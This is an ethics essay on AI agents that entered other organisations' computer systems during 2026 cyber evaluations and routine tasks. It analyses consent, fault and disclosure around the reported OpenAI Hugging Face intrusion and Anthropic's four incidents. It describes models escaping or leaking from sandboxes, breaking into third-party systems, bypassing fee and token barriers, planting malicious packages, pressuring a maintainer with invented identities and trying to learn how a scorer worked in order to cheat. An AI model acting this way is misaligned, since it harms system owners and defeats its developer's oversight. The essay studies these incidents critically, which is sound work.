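# The ethics of AI developers entering computer systems they do not own: consent, accidental damage, extracted data and disclosure

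## Authorisation, live systems and how AI companies end up inside other people's computers

In 2026 it emerged that several AI models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both published accounts of such incidents. The owners included private companies and government agencies, and some noticed nothing until the developer wrote to them. In most published cases, nobody at the developer had chosen the target. Either a test had reached further than its builders intended, or a model doing a routine task had got past a barrier. Whether any of these intrusions can be justified is an ethical question, but answering it draws on concepts developed earlier in computer security, mainly about who may test whose machines and how far permission extends.

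### Permission and its limits

In a penetration test, an organisation hires specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. The testers can use the same techniques as criminals, but they have authorisation, meaning permission to access a system in a stated way, given by someone entitled to grant it.

Such a permission covers only certain systems and actions, which make up its scope. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, an industry guide, distinguishes the scope, which sets what the testers will test, from the rules of engagement, which set how they will test it. *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US government's standards institute, adds that these rules are set before the test starts and authorise the testers to carry out defined activities without asking again.

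Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test the security of its online booking site at night, under a contract that excludes the patient-record system. A tester who breaks into the booking site at two in the morning has done what the hospital paid for. If the tester then uses the booking site to get into the patient-record system, that access is unauthorised, even though the contract is still in force.

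A bug bounty is a standing offer that lets outsiders test named systems under stated rules, usually for payment, without an individual contract. A retailer might invite anyone to look for flaws in its web shop, but forbid tests that slow the site down and require participants to stop as soon as they see a customer's details. Permission extends only to what the offer covers, so participants have no permission to test the retailer's warehouse computers if the offer does not mention them. A company that has published no offer has not given outsiders this kind of permission.

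### Private copies and live systems

Much security research needs no permission from other computer owners because it never touches their machines. A researcher can install a program on her own computer, fill it with made-up data, disconnect from the network and attack it for months. If the program crashes, she restarts it. A live system is one that somebody runs for real use, so an attack affects that person and everyone who depends on the system, even if the software is identical to the researcher's copy.

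Studying a private copy can reveal flaws in the software, but not mistakes in how a particular owner has set it up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A weak password belongs to one owner's installation, so a private copy would not reveal it. Anyone who wants to defend testing live systems without permission has to start from problems like this, since a private copy is often enough to find flaws in the software itself.

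### A ladder of intrusiveness

Probing is any attempt to find or use weaknesses in a system, from scanning it to copying data out of it. That covers acts of very different seriousness. An imaginary online bookshop and an uninvited outsider can show the steps:

1. **Scanning.** The outsider checks which connections the shop's server accepts, which is what a port scanner does in Salesforce's glossary for trainee testers.
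2. **Trying a login.** The outsider types a common password into the staff login page, and it fails.
3. **Gaining access.** Another password works, and the staff menu opens.
4. **Reading data.** The outsider opens one customer's order and looks at it.
5. **Copying data.** The outsider downloads the whole customer list.
6. **Changing or disabling something.** The outsider deletes a week's orders.

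Intrusion, meaning probing that gains access the owner did not allow, starts at the third rung of the ladder. AI models have acted at both ends of it. One of Anthropic's test models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. Another downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, according to a fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026.

The rungs measure how far into a system someone has gone, which is not quite the same as how much harm they do. A heavy scan can disrupt a fragile machine, and someone who copies nothing may still read something damaging. Reading and copying are also harder to separate with AI models, because developers keep transcripts of what their models do, and what a model reads on a stranger's server can end up in them. Anthropic was able to review 141,006 past test runs because it had kept such transcripts.

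### Why developers set models to break into things

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to act over many steps. It can run a command, look at the result, and try something else when the command fails. The test runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an agent can make many attempts before a person checks its work.

Developers use agents like these in cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security experts also train on. The evaluators invent a scenario, hide secret information (the "flag") on another machine in the test network, and tell the model to break in and fetch it, without specifying how. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 such challenges and later added tests of whether a model can find previously unknown flaws.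 More elaborate exercises take place on a cyber range, which the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as a controlled, simulated network that mimics real systems.

Evaluators test a model's hacking ability before release because its developer cannot design suitable safeguards, or judge whether to release the model, without knowing what it could do for a criminal. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking, since those would hide the ability being tested. AISI also gave its agents access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it.

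Each choice makes sense for measurement. Together, they produce an agent with instructions to attack, fewer safeguards than the public version, and a target designed to look real. If the agent is also supposed to stay offline, a great deal depends on how well the test environment isolates it. Anthropic accepts this, writing that running models without their usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

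Scope is a weak point here too. A hired penetration tester can read the contract and ask the client questions. An agent in an automated test relies mostly on its prompt, which may leave out what the evaluators intended. In an account of tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) explains that AISI meant its agents to attack only the simulated range. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could and could not use the internet. Anthropic's prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope.

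One Claude model treated a real company as a legitimate target because it could reach the company's systems and the company shared a name with the fictional target. OpenAI reports a similar coincidence in a test that Irregular, a security-testing firm, ran on OpenAI's models, in which the model also exploited a real website. Clearer prompts might well have prevented both attacks, but no prompt could have authorised them, because evaluators can authorise attacks only on their own systems.

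### Three routes into someone else's system

The simplest route is an *ordered intrusion*, in which a person decides to enter a system without the owner's permission and uses AI to do it. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the way in was third-party software. Because an AI developer owned the systems in this case, it is a useful check on any principle a developer might want to apply to its own conduct.

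A *leaking test* is a cyber evaluation that its builders meant to seal off but that reaches the real internet. Anthropic reported three such incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September, all from tests by one outside partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes two kinds of leak. In a misconfiguration, somebody has left a path open by mistake, as in Anthropic's cases. In an escape, the model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, the isolated environment that holds it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had escaped their sandbox in this way before entering the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

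The remaining route involves no hacking exercise. An *overreaching agent* meets a barrier during an ordinary task and gets around it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes smaller instances of the same behaviour. Among other things, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own browsing tool. Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than its test incidents, with minimal real-world impact. Getting around a token or fee requirement bypasses a barrier set by the site's owner. The browsing tool's limits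 were set by the developer, so a model that evades them disobeys its developer but does not necessarily wrong anyone outside the company.

Some cases fall between the routes. In a July 2026 cyber evaluation, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment, and their task was hacking rather than ordinary work. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and were directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

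AISI found no resulting real-world harm. An attempt that fails to gain access is probing rather than intrusion, but that offers little reassurance, since AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier. The developer's role was also split between Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied the models, and a government body, which designed and ran the test.

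### What the routes share and where they part

These routes can all look much the same to the system's owner. Something has been in the system without permission, and the owner has to find out how far it got, change passwords and perhaps warn customers. Every route therefore raises the moral questions of whether any permission covered the entry and, if not, whether some benefit could make up for that. Somebody also has to answer for any damage, decide what happens to data that left the system, and tell the owner soon enough for the information to be useful.

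Whether anyone could have asked permission first depends on the route. A person who orders an intrusion knows the target and can write to its owner beforehand. Evaluators whose test leaks do not know that there is a target, so they cannot ask its owner. Their duties are to check every path to the internet before the test begins and to watch the run as it happens. Anthropic lists both among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Neither asking nor containment quite fits an overreaching agent, because the developer cannot write to every website in advance and cannot cut the agent off from the internet when the task is to search it. The developer has to rely on how it trains the agent to behave when a site refuses it, and on what its monitoring can catch.

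The possible justifications also differ. Someone who orders an intrusion can at least claim to have been looking for weaknesses so that the owner could fix them, whereas the Medicare agent was looking for figures on medicine spending. If an owner repairs a flaw because an agent happened to get in through it, the repair is a real benefit, but it was not the purpose of the intrusion.

People who direct an intrusion can follow it as it unfolds, but an AI developer may learn of one only months later. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January 2026, and the company identified it in August because its first search of the records had missed a set of transcripts. For those seven months, it could not have warned the owners or dealt properly with anything the model had copied.

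The routes differ most in intention, at least in law. The law firm Sparke Helmore explains that under Australia's Criminal Code, the prosecution has to prove that a person intended to cause the unauthorised access, which could be difficult where a model acts of its own accord or outside its parameters. Someone who orders an intrusion has that intention. In a leaking test or an overreaching agent's run, people chose to build the test, turn off the filters or send the agent onto the internet, but they did not choose the break-in.

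## Whether an intrusion nobody ordered is the developer's act

It is easy to say whose act an intrusion is when a person orders it, but harder when an AI model breaks into a stranger's system during a test that its developer meant to keep isolated. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. One company had much more warning than the other, which greatly affects how much blame each deserves.

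### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with its usual filters against hacking turned off. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, with reduced safeguards.

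Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to try something forbidden.

The first signs came two months earlier, during training. On May 8, an agent that could not finish its task offline tried and failed to reach the internet through one of OpenAI's internal services. On May 12, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became an improvised message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By May 26, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed some instances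 of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents continued until they caused an outage of the service on July 4. The next day, OpenAI opened a security incident, found evidence of the takeover and took the service offline. Staff closed the routes they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

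Agents were back on the internet by July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI reading transcripts. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder.

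OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the intrusion. OpenAI says that one of its monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and that it made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, after contacting Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. California sued OpenAI in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face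 told it about the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the hack.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Even in OpenAI's version, the alert came six days after the intrusion ended, and a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems triggered it.

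### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21, Anthropic began searching its own records. It found six test runs, all capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The runs had an open internet connection, although Anthropic's prompts had ruled one out. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed the mistake until the review.

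The models reacted differently when their targets began to look real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. It recognised in all four that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package, and wrote early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

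The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways to reach the target. It ended up taking administrator control of a third party's machine.

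In July, before it knew about this last case, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been misled. They had been told they had no internet access, which partly excuses their mistaking a real website for part of the test.

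### What changed in September

Anthropic withdrew that reading in September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed two flaws in the models as well as the misconfiguration. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

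The best evidence of bias is a comparison between Mythos 5's judgments during its incident and those of fresh copies of the same model. Researchers showed the copies the outputs that Mythos 5 had received, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

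The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route in every replay. These results suggest that the model's talk of a simulation does little to explain what it did, although a few edited replays cannot settle what it actually believed.

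Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually said that the company was real and that it had authorisation when researchers stopped it mid-attack to ask. When they asked who had given that authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none. Adding a notice forbidding access on the target's system cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the real site from about 69% to 23%. The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but it was probably luck, since that model backed off in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

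Anthropic then built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The exercise did not replay the original incidents, an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often models would act this way on the real internet, but they are better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad and that its successors still have the problem.

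### Four grades of fault

Suppose a demolition firm brings down a wall and it lands on the neighbour's greenhouse. If the firm was aiming for the greenhouse, it caused the damage with *intention*. If the foreman saw that the wall might fall that way and went ahead without a good reason, that is *recklessness*. If nobody noticed the danger but a competent firm would have checked, that is *negligence*. If the firm checked properly and a hidden crack sent the wall the wrong way, we might still expect it to pay for the greenhouse because it chose to do dangerous work next door. This is *strict responsibility*, which does not depend on anyone having done anything wrong.

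Anthropic's finding of "recklessness" is about its models. A developer can handle a reckless model carefully, so the finding does not establish how reckless the company was. That depends on what people at the company knew and did.

Nobody has produced evidence that either company intended to enter anyone's systems. Both told their models to attack, but that instruction does not show they intended the intrusions, just as an archery coach who says "shoot" does not intend to hit a walker behind the target.

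OpenAI may have been reckless. By the time evaluations resumed on July 7, one team had seen forbidden internet access, on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue, and other responders had found that agents had taken over an internal service. In its defence, OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. If that is right, several people each knew some of the warning signs, but perhaps none of them knowingly took the whole risk.

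That defence has limits, because the people who restarted the tests knew that agents had seized control of a service inside the test environment and that the same kind of agents would run there again. They fixed the flaws they had found, so they were not indifferent. Whether they were reckless depends on whether anyone considered that there might be another flaw and took the risk anyway. OpenAI's published account does not settle this, but a court may be able to find out.

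Negligence is much easier to argue. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the monitoring it has since deployed, in which a program reads the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already used this kind of monitoring on its internal coding agents, so it would not have needed to invent anything. An administrator-level takeover of the test environment was a fairly clear warning at the time, even allowing for hindsight.

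Anthropic looks less reckless than OpenAI, mainly because it had noticed less. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the open connection. The company had seen milder forms of both flaws in earlier models, which was a reason to take precautions but did not mean it knew that a particular test was exposed.

Anthropic does no better on negligence. It admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to harden its security, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. Anthropic was worried enough about its models to reassign those engineers, so it had reason to check whether its hacking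 tests were offline.

Anthropic has pointed out that its models used access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's models broke through a barrier. This difference may well count in favour of Anthropic's models, but it does not obviously count in favour of Anthropic. Leaving access open is the more ordinary kind of carelessness, and OpenAI can at least say that its models used previously unknown flaws.

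Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that had not practised on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. Anthropic says that staff found this version more usable, that its alignment scores were slightly worse but within the usual variation, and that there was little evidence at the time that the exercises helped. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. On those facts, the decision seems more like a misjudgment than carelessness, though it put strangers at risk.

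The argument for strict responsibility starts from the fact that developers run these tests as part of building models they want to sell. The tests put other people's systems at risk, and those people did not agree to it and had no way of knowing. If an accident happens that no reasonable care would have prevented, it seems fairer for the developer to pay for the clean-up than for whichever company its model happened to find.

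Strict responsibility only requires the developer to cover the damage. It does not forbid the test or call the developer wicked. Having to pay for every accident could still lead developers to run fewer tests, which is a reasonable worry if the tests protect the public too. If they do, there may be a case for sharing the cost through insurance or taxes, but hardly for leaving it with the victim.

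### "The model acted alone"

OpenAI describes the July events as "dangerous actions that no human directed". This seems accurate, but using it as a defence would require assuming that people are responsible only for what they direct, which almost nobody accepts. Dog owners are responsible for bites they did not command, and employers for much of what their staff do at work.

A better version of the defence appeals to free choice. If a shop sells a kitchen knife to an adult who then stabs someone, we blame the buyer, because he understood what he was doing and chose to do it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board realised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway, so perhaps the agents are to blame rather than the developer.

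Unlike a shop, which does not shape its buyers' character, OpenAI shaped both the model's character and the situation in which it chose to attack Hugging Face. The company trained the research model for persistence, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model. OpenAI then gave the model tasks that may have had no solution and removed the usual safeguards.

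Someone who thinks that AI models can be blameworthy can blame the agents without blaming OpenAI any less. Whether or not the agents are blameworthy, the practical duties fall on OpenAI, because a model cannot compensate Hugging Face or change how the next test is run.

### "The model thought it was a simulation"

Anthropic's first reading rested mainly on Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation, but this helps the developer less than one might expect. Even if the belief was sincere, Anthropic's prompt had told the model so. An honest false belief would excuse the model by shifting responsibility to the people who gave it the false information. They believed it too, so they made a mistake rather than deceiving the model, but it was their job to check.

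If the model's belief was biased, as Anthropic came to think, then part of the problem was how the model handled inconvenient evidence, and Anthropic had trained the model. Whether the belief was sincere determines whether to fix the prompt or the training, but the developer is responsible for the incident in either case.

The defence also covers fewer cases than it first seemed to. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and treated the strangers' machines as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company, and one noted during the attack that it was "potentially outside intended scope".

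### "Our testing partner left the door open"

OpenAI cannot use this defence for the Hugging Face intrusion, because it ran that test itself, but Anthropic can use it up to a point. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's four incidents, all from Irregular's tests, as a single problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four model failures. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at all three companies involved Irregular.

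Irregular is a specialist, and relying on specialists is usually sensible. If a hospital hires a qualified electrician and the wiring fails, the electrician deserves a good share of the blame. Irregular probably does too, since it built the environment and gave its fictional company a name that a real company was already using.

However, Anthropic still controlled a lot. It supplied models without their usual safeguards, its prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the abort command that failed in January was part of its software. It also held the transcripts, so it could discover that something had gone wrong. A developer that hires a specialist still has a duty to check on work that could hurt other people.

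Anthropic does not rely heavily on this defence. It writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In the spirit of a review that avoids blaming anyone, it is committing to repairs without accepting fault. Under its new rules, partners should confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, make sure that each challenge can be solved, spell out what is off limits and have a monitor end any run that goes out of bounds. Tightening rules after an accident is not an admission of negligence, and we should be glad when companies do it. Still, none of these measures needed a scientific breakthrough, and it is hard to see why they were not in place earlier.

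### Unprecedented and foreseeable

OpenAI first called the Hugging Face intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident", and later a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The California Attorney General calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General adds that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

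Both could be right, since an event can be the first of its kind and still be expected. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes that developers had long expected an incident like this and that it was an "open secret" among them. By early July, OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet once and taken over part of the test environment. This general kind of event, in which agents get out of a hacking test and enter someone else's system, was therefore easy to predict, though nobody could have predicted that agents would enter Hugging Face on July 11.

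"Entirely" goes too far, though, because the agents relied on flaws that nobody had known about, and hundreds of them coordinated in a way that OpenAI had not planned for. The state's allegations are also still unproven. One is that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a warning that one has understood is reckless, while missing it is at most negligent, and the published evidence supports "missed" better than "ignored".

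"Warning shot" is also misleading, because it suggests that the warning came in July. It did for other developers, but OpenAI had already had its own warnings in May and June.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. California claims that OpenAI's practices amount to a public nuisance, and it wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices.

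OpenAI has a point about consistency, because the negligence case against Anthropic is about as strong as the one against OpenAI. But similar conduct by other labs does not make OpenAI innocent, and prosecutors could reasonably start with the company that had the most warning and whose agents did the most. The reply also weakens any claim of surprise, because if every major lab had identified the challenge before July, OpenAI had good reason to prepare for it.

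### Surprise the second time

Surprise is a decent excuse when someone did not foresee a harm and could not reasonably have been expected to, but it soon weakens as similar incidents become known. After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two such reports in nine days did not prove an industry pattern but showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Any developer whose model gets out of a hacking test after that will struggle to claim that it did not know of the risk.

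Anthropic found its incidents in old records, so it could hardly have been ignoring OpenAI's example when they happened. But it already had an unread record of its own incident from January, and its failure to notice that first accident is a weak excuse for being surprised by the next one.

OpenAI's position is worse, because the July attack was in some respects a second occurrence. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run had used login tokens they found online to create repositories on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. It is not clear that anyone at the company knew about the May incident at the time, but someone there did know that agents had been getting onto the internet.

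A developer can be at fault for skipping precautions without having predicted the details of an intrusion. Sealing a test properly, watching it and being ready to stop it all help against escapes that nobody has thought of yet. A developer could object that each incident is new because it involves a different flaw, a different victim and perhaps model behaviour nobody has seen before. But any accident is new if described in enough detail, so the risk should be described broadly enough to cover everything these precautions guard against.

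A developer is also more at fault if it repeats a mistake after learning of the risk. Anthropic now knows that its newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of simulated runs. It can still test them without being reckless, because the tests have a good purpose and it has added several layers of protection. Testing them again behind a single unchecked layer would be worse than negligent. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On June 27, its responders confirmed that the suspicious activity was real but let the run continue. If they did the same today, they would knowingly be taking a risk their company has told them not to take.

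## What counts as consent, and who can give it

A developer is not intruding if the system's owner agreed to let it in. Nobody had asked the owners in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so there was little doubt that consent was missing. Consent is harder to judge when a company has invited outsiders to test its systems, has left a system open to anyone who finds it, or keeps thousands of people's data on software that another company runs.

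### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid if the person who gives it is entitled to, knows what they are agreeing to, agrees freely, agrees to something specific and can change their mind. Suppose a veterinary practice agrees to let a security firm attack its appointment system. The permission is invalid if the only person who signed was a trainee with no authority over the computers. It is also invalid if the firm hid that an unsupervised AI agent would do the work, since the practice might well have refused had it known, or if the firm got the signature by threatening to publish a flaw. Permission to test the appointment system does not cover payroll. If the practice rings at midnight because its computers have become very slow, the firm has to stop, even if the contract runs until six.

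AI agents can be hard to stop in practice, as in Anthropic's January incident, when the abort command failed. A tester who cannot reliably stop an agent should not accept permission to run it on someone else's live system.

Permission depends on what the owner has agreed to, whatever the visitor believes, so Claude Opus 4.7's claims to be authorised counted for nothing.

Valid permission makes the firm's break-in to the appointment system a service to the practice, when the same commands would otherwise wrong it. But a permitted test can still be unwise, and permission removes only the complaint of whoever gave it. If the attack also knocks out the pharmacy next door, which shares the practice's internet connection, the pharmacist's complaint is as strong as it would be if the practice had never agreed.

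One argument for requiring permission even when an intruder damages nothing is that people have a right to decide who goes through their files. On this view, a stranger who reads your diary and puts it back has still wronged you. The argument is less convincing for a company's sales software.

Spafford (1990) gives a more practical answer in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* He argues that whoever runs a critical system cannot take an intruder's word that they were only looking, because an intruder who had done damage would say the same thing. The owner has to fear the worst and check everything. A tester with permission spares the owner most of that work, since the owner knows who was there and why. Even the most careful uninvited visitor therefore creates work that the owner never agreed to.

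### Express, tacit, hypothetical and after-the-fact consent

The veterinary practice gave *express* consent, meaning it explicitly stated its agreement. This is the clearest kind of consent because both sides can check what they agreed. If the tester is unsure whether the practice's text-message reminders count as part of the appointment system, she can check the contract or ask.

People give *tacit* consent through what they do. Someone who puts a recipe site on the web has plainly agreed to have readers, without giving anyone in particular permission, because everybody understands what publishing a recipe means. Silence can also be tacit consent, but only from someone who knows there is something to object to. Some of the owners whose systems AI models entered in 2026 noticed nothing until the developer wrote to them, so their earlier silence was not consent.

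*Hypothetical* consent is the agreement somebody would have given if asked. Spafford imagines an emergency in which a computer holds medical data that could save a patient's life, and nobody can find the authorised users. He thinks breaking in might well be the right thing to do, but only as a wrong that prevents a greater one. Someone who believes in hypothetical consent could go further and say the break-in does not wrong the patient at all, since the patient would obviously have agreed. That seems right about the patient, but less clear for everyone else with records on the same machine.

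On either reading, the example works only because there is no time to ask and no serious doubt about the answer. A company that goes looking for flaws in other people's systems can usually write to the owners first, and many would refuse. If it doesn't ask because it expects a refusal, it can hardly claim that they would have agreed. Evaluators whose test accidentally reaches someone else's system have no chance to ask, but that is no reason to think the owner would have agreed.

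After-the-fact consent is better described as forgiveness. Suppose a stranger gets into a florist's online shop through a flaw and reports it to her, and she thanks him. Her thanks may settle any grievance between them, and she can decide what he should do with any data he still has. But he had no permission when he went in, and he was gambling on her reaction. If her thanks could make the entry permissible afterward, any intruder could take the same gamble. She also has a reason to be polite, since he may have a copy of her customer list.

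### The open-door argument

Intruders sometimes point out that the system was open to anyone. As an argument for consent, this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone on the internet could reach the system.
2. If anyone can reach a system, its owner permits anyone to enter it.
3. Therefore, the owner permitted the entry.

The first premise is true of fewer cases than it seems. If an intruder has to guess a password, the public can reach the login page but not what is behind it. If "reachable" included every system that a skilled attacker can get into, the second premise would permit every successful break-in. The argument could therefore work only where there was no barrier at all. Even a weak password is a barrier, so the argument fails for the systems that Claude entered by exploiting weak passwords in Anthropic's incidents.

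Being able to reach a page does not by itself establish the owner's permission, which comes from what the owner published and why. The best support for the second premise is the ordinary web, where people open millions of pages a day without asking, and it would be absurd to call them all trespassers. But the recipe site's owner agreed to readers by putting up pages for them to read. If she forgets to lock the page where she edits the site, strangers can reach it just as easily, although she never meant it for them.

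Spafford objects to the second premise by comparing computers with houses and cars. Most people who break into computers, he writes, would never walk down a street trying every door until one opened and then search through the drawers. A burglar cannot excuse himself by blaming the victim's poor locks. Spafford also rejects the excuse that an intruder is using only spare computing capacity. Nobody may drive off in his car just because he is not using it, or hold a party in his house while he is at work.

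These comparisons are less helpful for the modern web, which barely existed when Spafford was writing. Houses are private unless somebody invites you in, but most web pages are meant for strangers, and often the only way to find out whether a page is public is to request it. Someone who follows a link and finds a company's customer list has done nothing wrong yet. Once she realises what it is, though, she knows the company did not mean to publish it, and she cannot excuse downloading it by saying she took the open page for an invitation.

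Carelessness does not create permission, so a defender of the argument cannot justify entry by saying that an owner who could easily have locked a system, but did not, has accepted the risk of visitors. If a housing charity leaves its tenants' files exposed, it has let the tenants down, and a stranger who reads the files wrongs them further. Spafford also points out that many organisations run systems that a vendor maintains and that they cannot fix or upgrade on their own.

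Denning's *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems* describes the intruders more sympathetically. Her initial findings suggested that they break in to learn and explore, would rather be useful than do harm, and often hold themselves to strict standards. If so, many of them deserve less blame than Spafford's burglars. But good intentions don't give them the owner's permission, and the owner still has to check the system afterward.

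### Whether a barrier is a refusal

A locked page should be good evidence that its owner refuses access, even if an unlocked one is only weak evidence of permission. Anthropic's review of October 9, 2026 includes a category of cases that test this idea, in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token (a code that lets a site recognise an approved user) or a fee. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes the data reached by getting past restrictions as "certain public data". If the data was public, this raises the question of what the owner had refused.

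A public swimming pool is open to anyone who buys a ticket. Someone who climbs the back fence enters a place that is open to them, but without meeting the condition for entry. A fee on a website works the same way. The owner is willing to let people have the data if they pay, and a model that gets around the fee takes the data on terms the owner did not offer.

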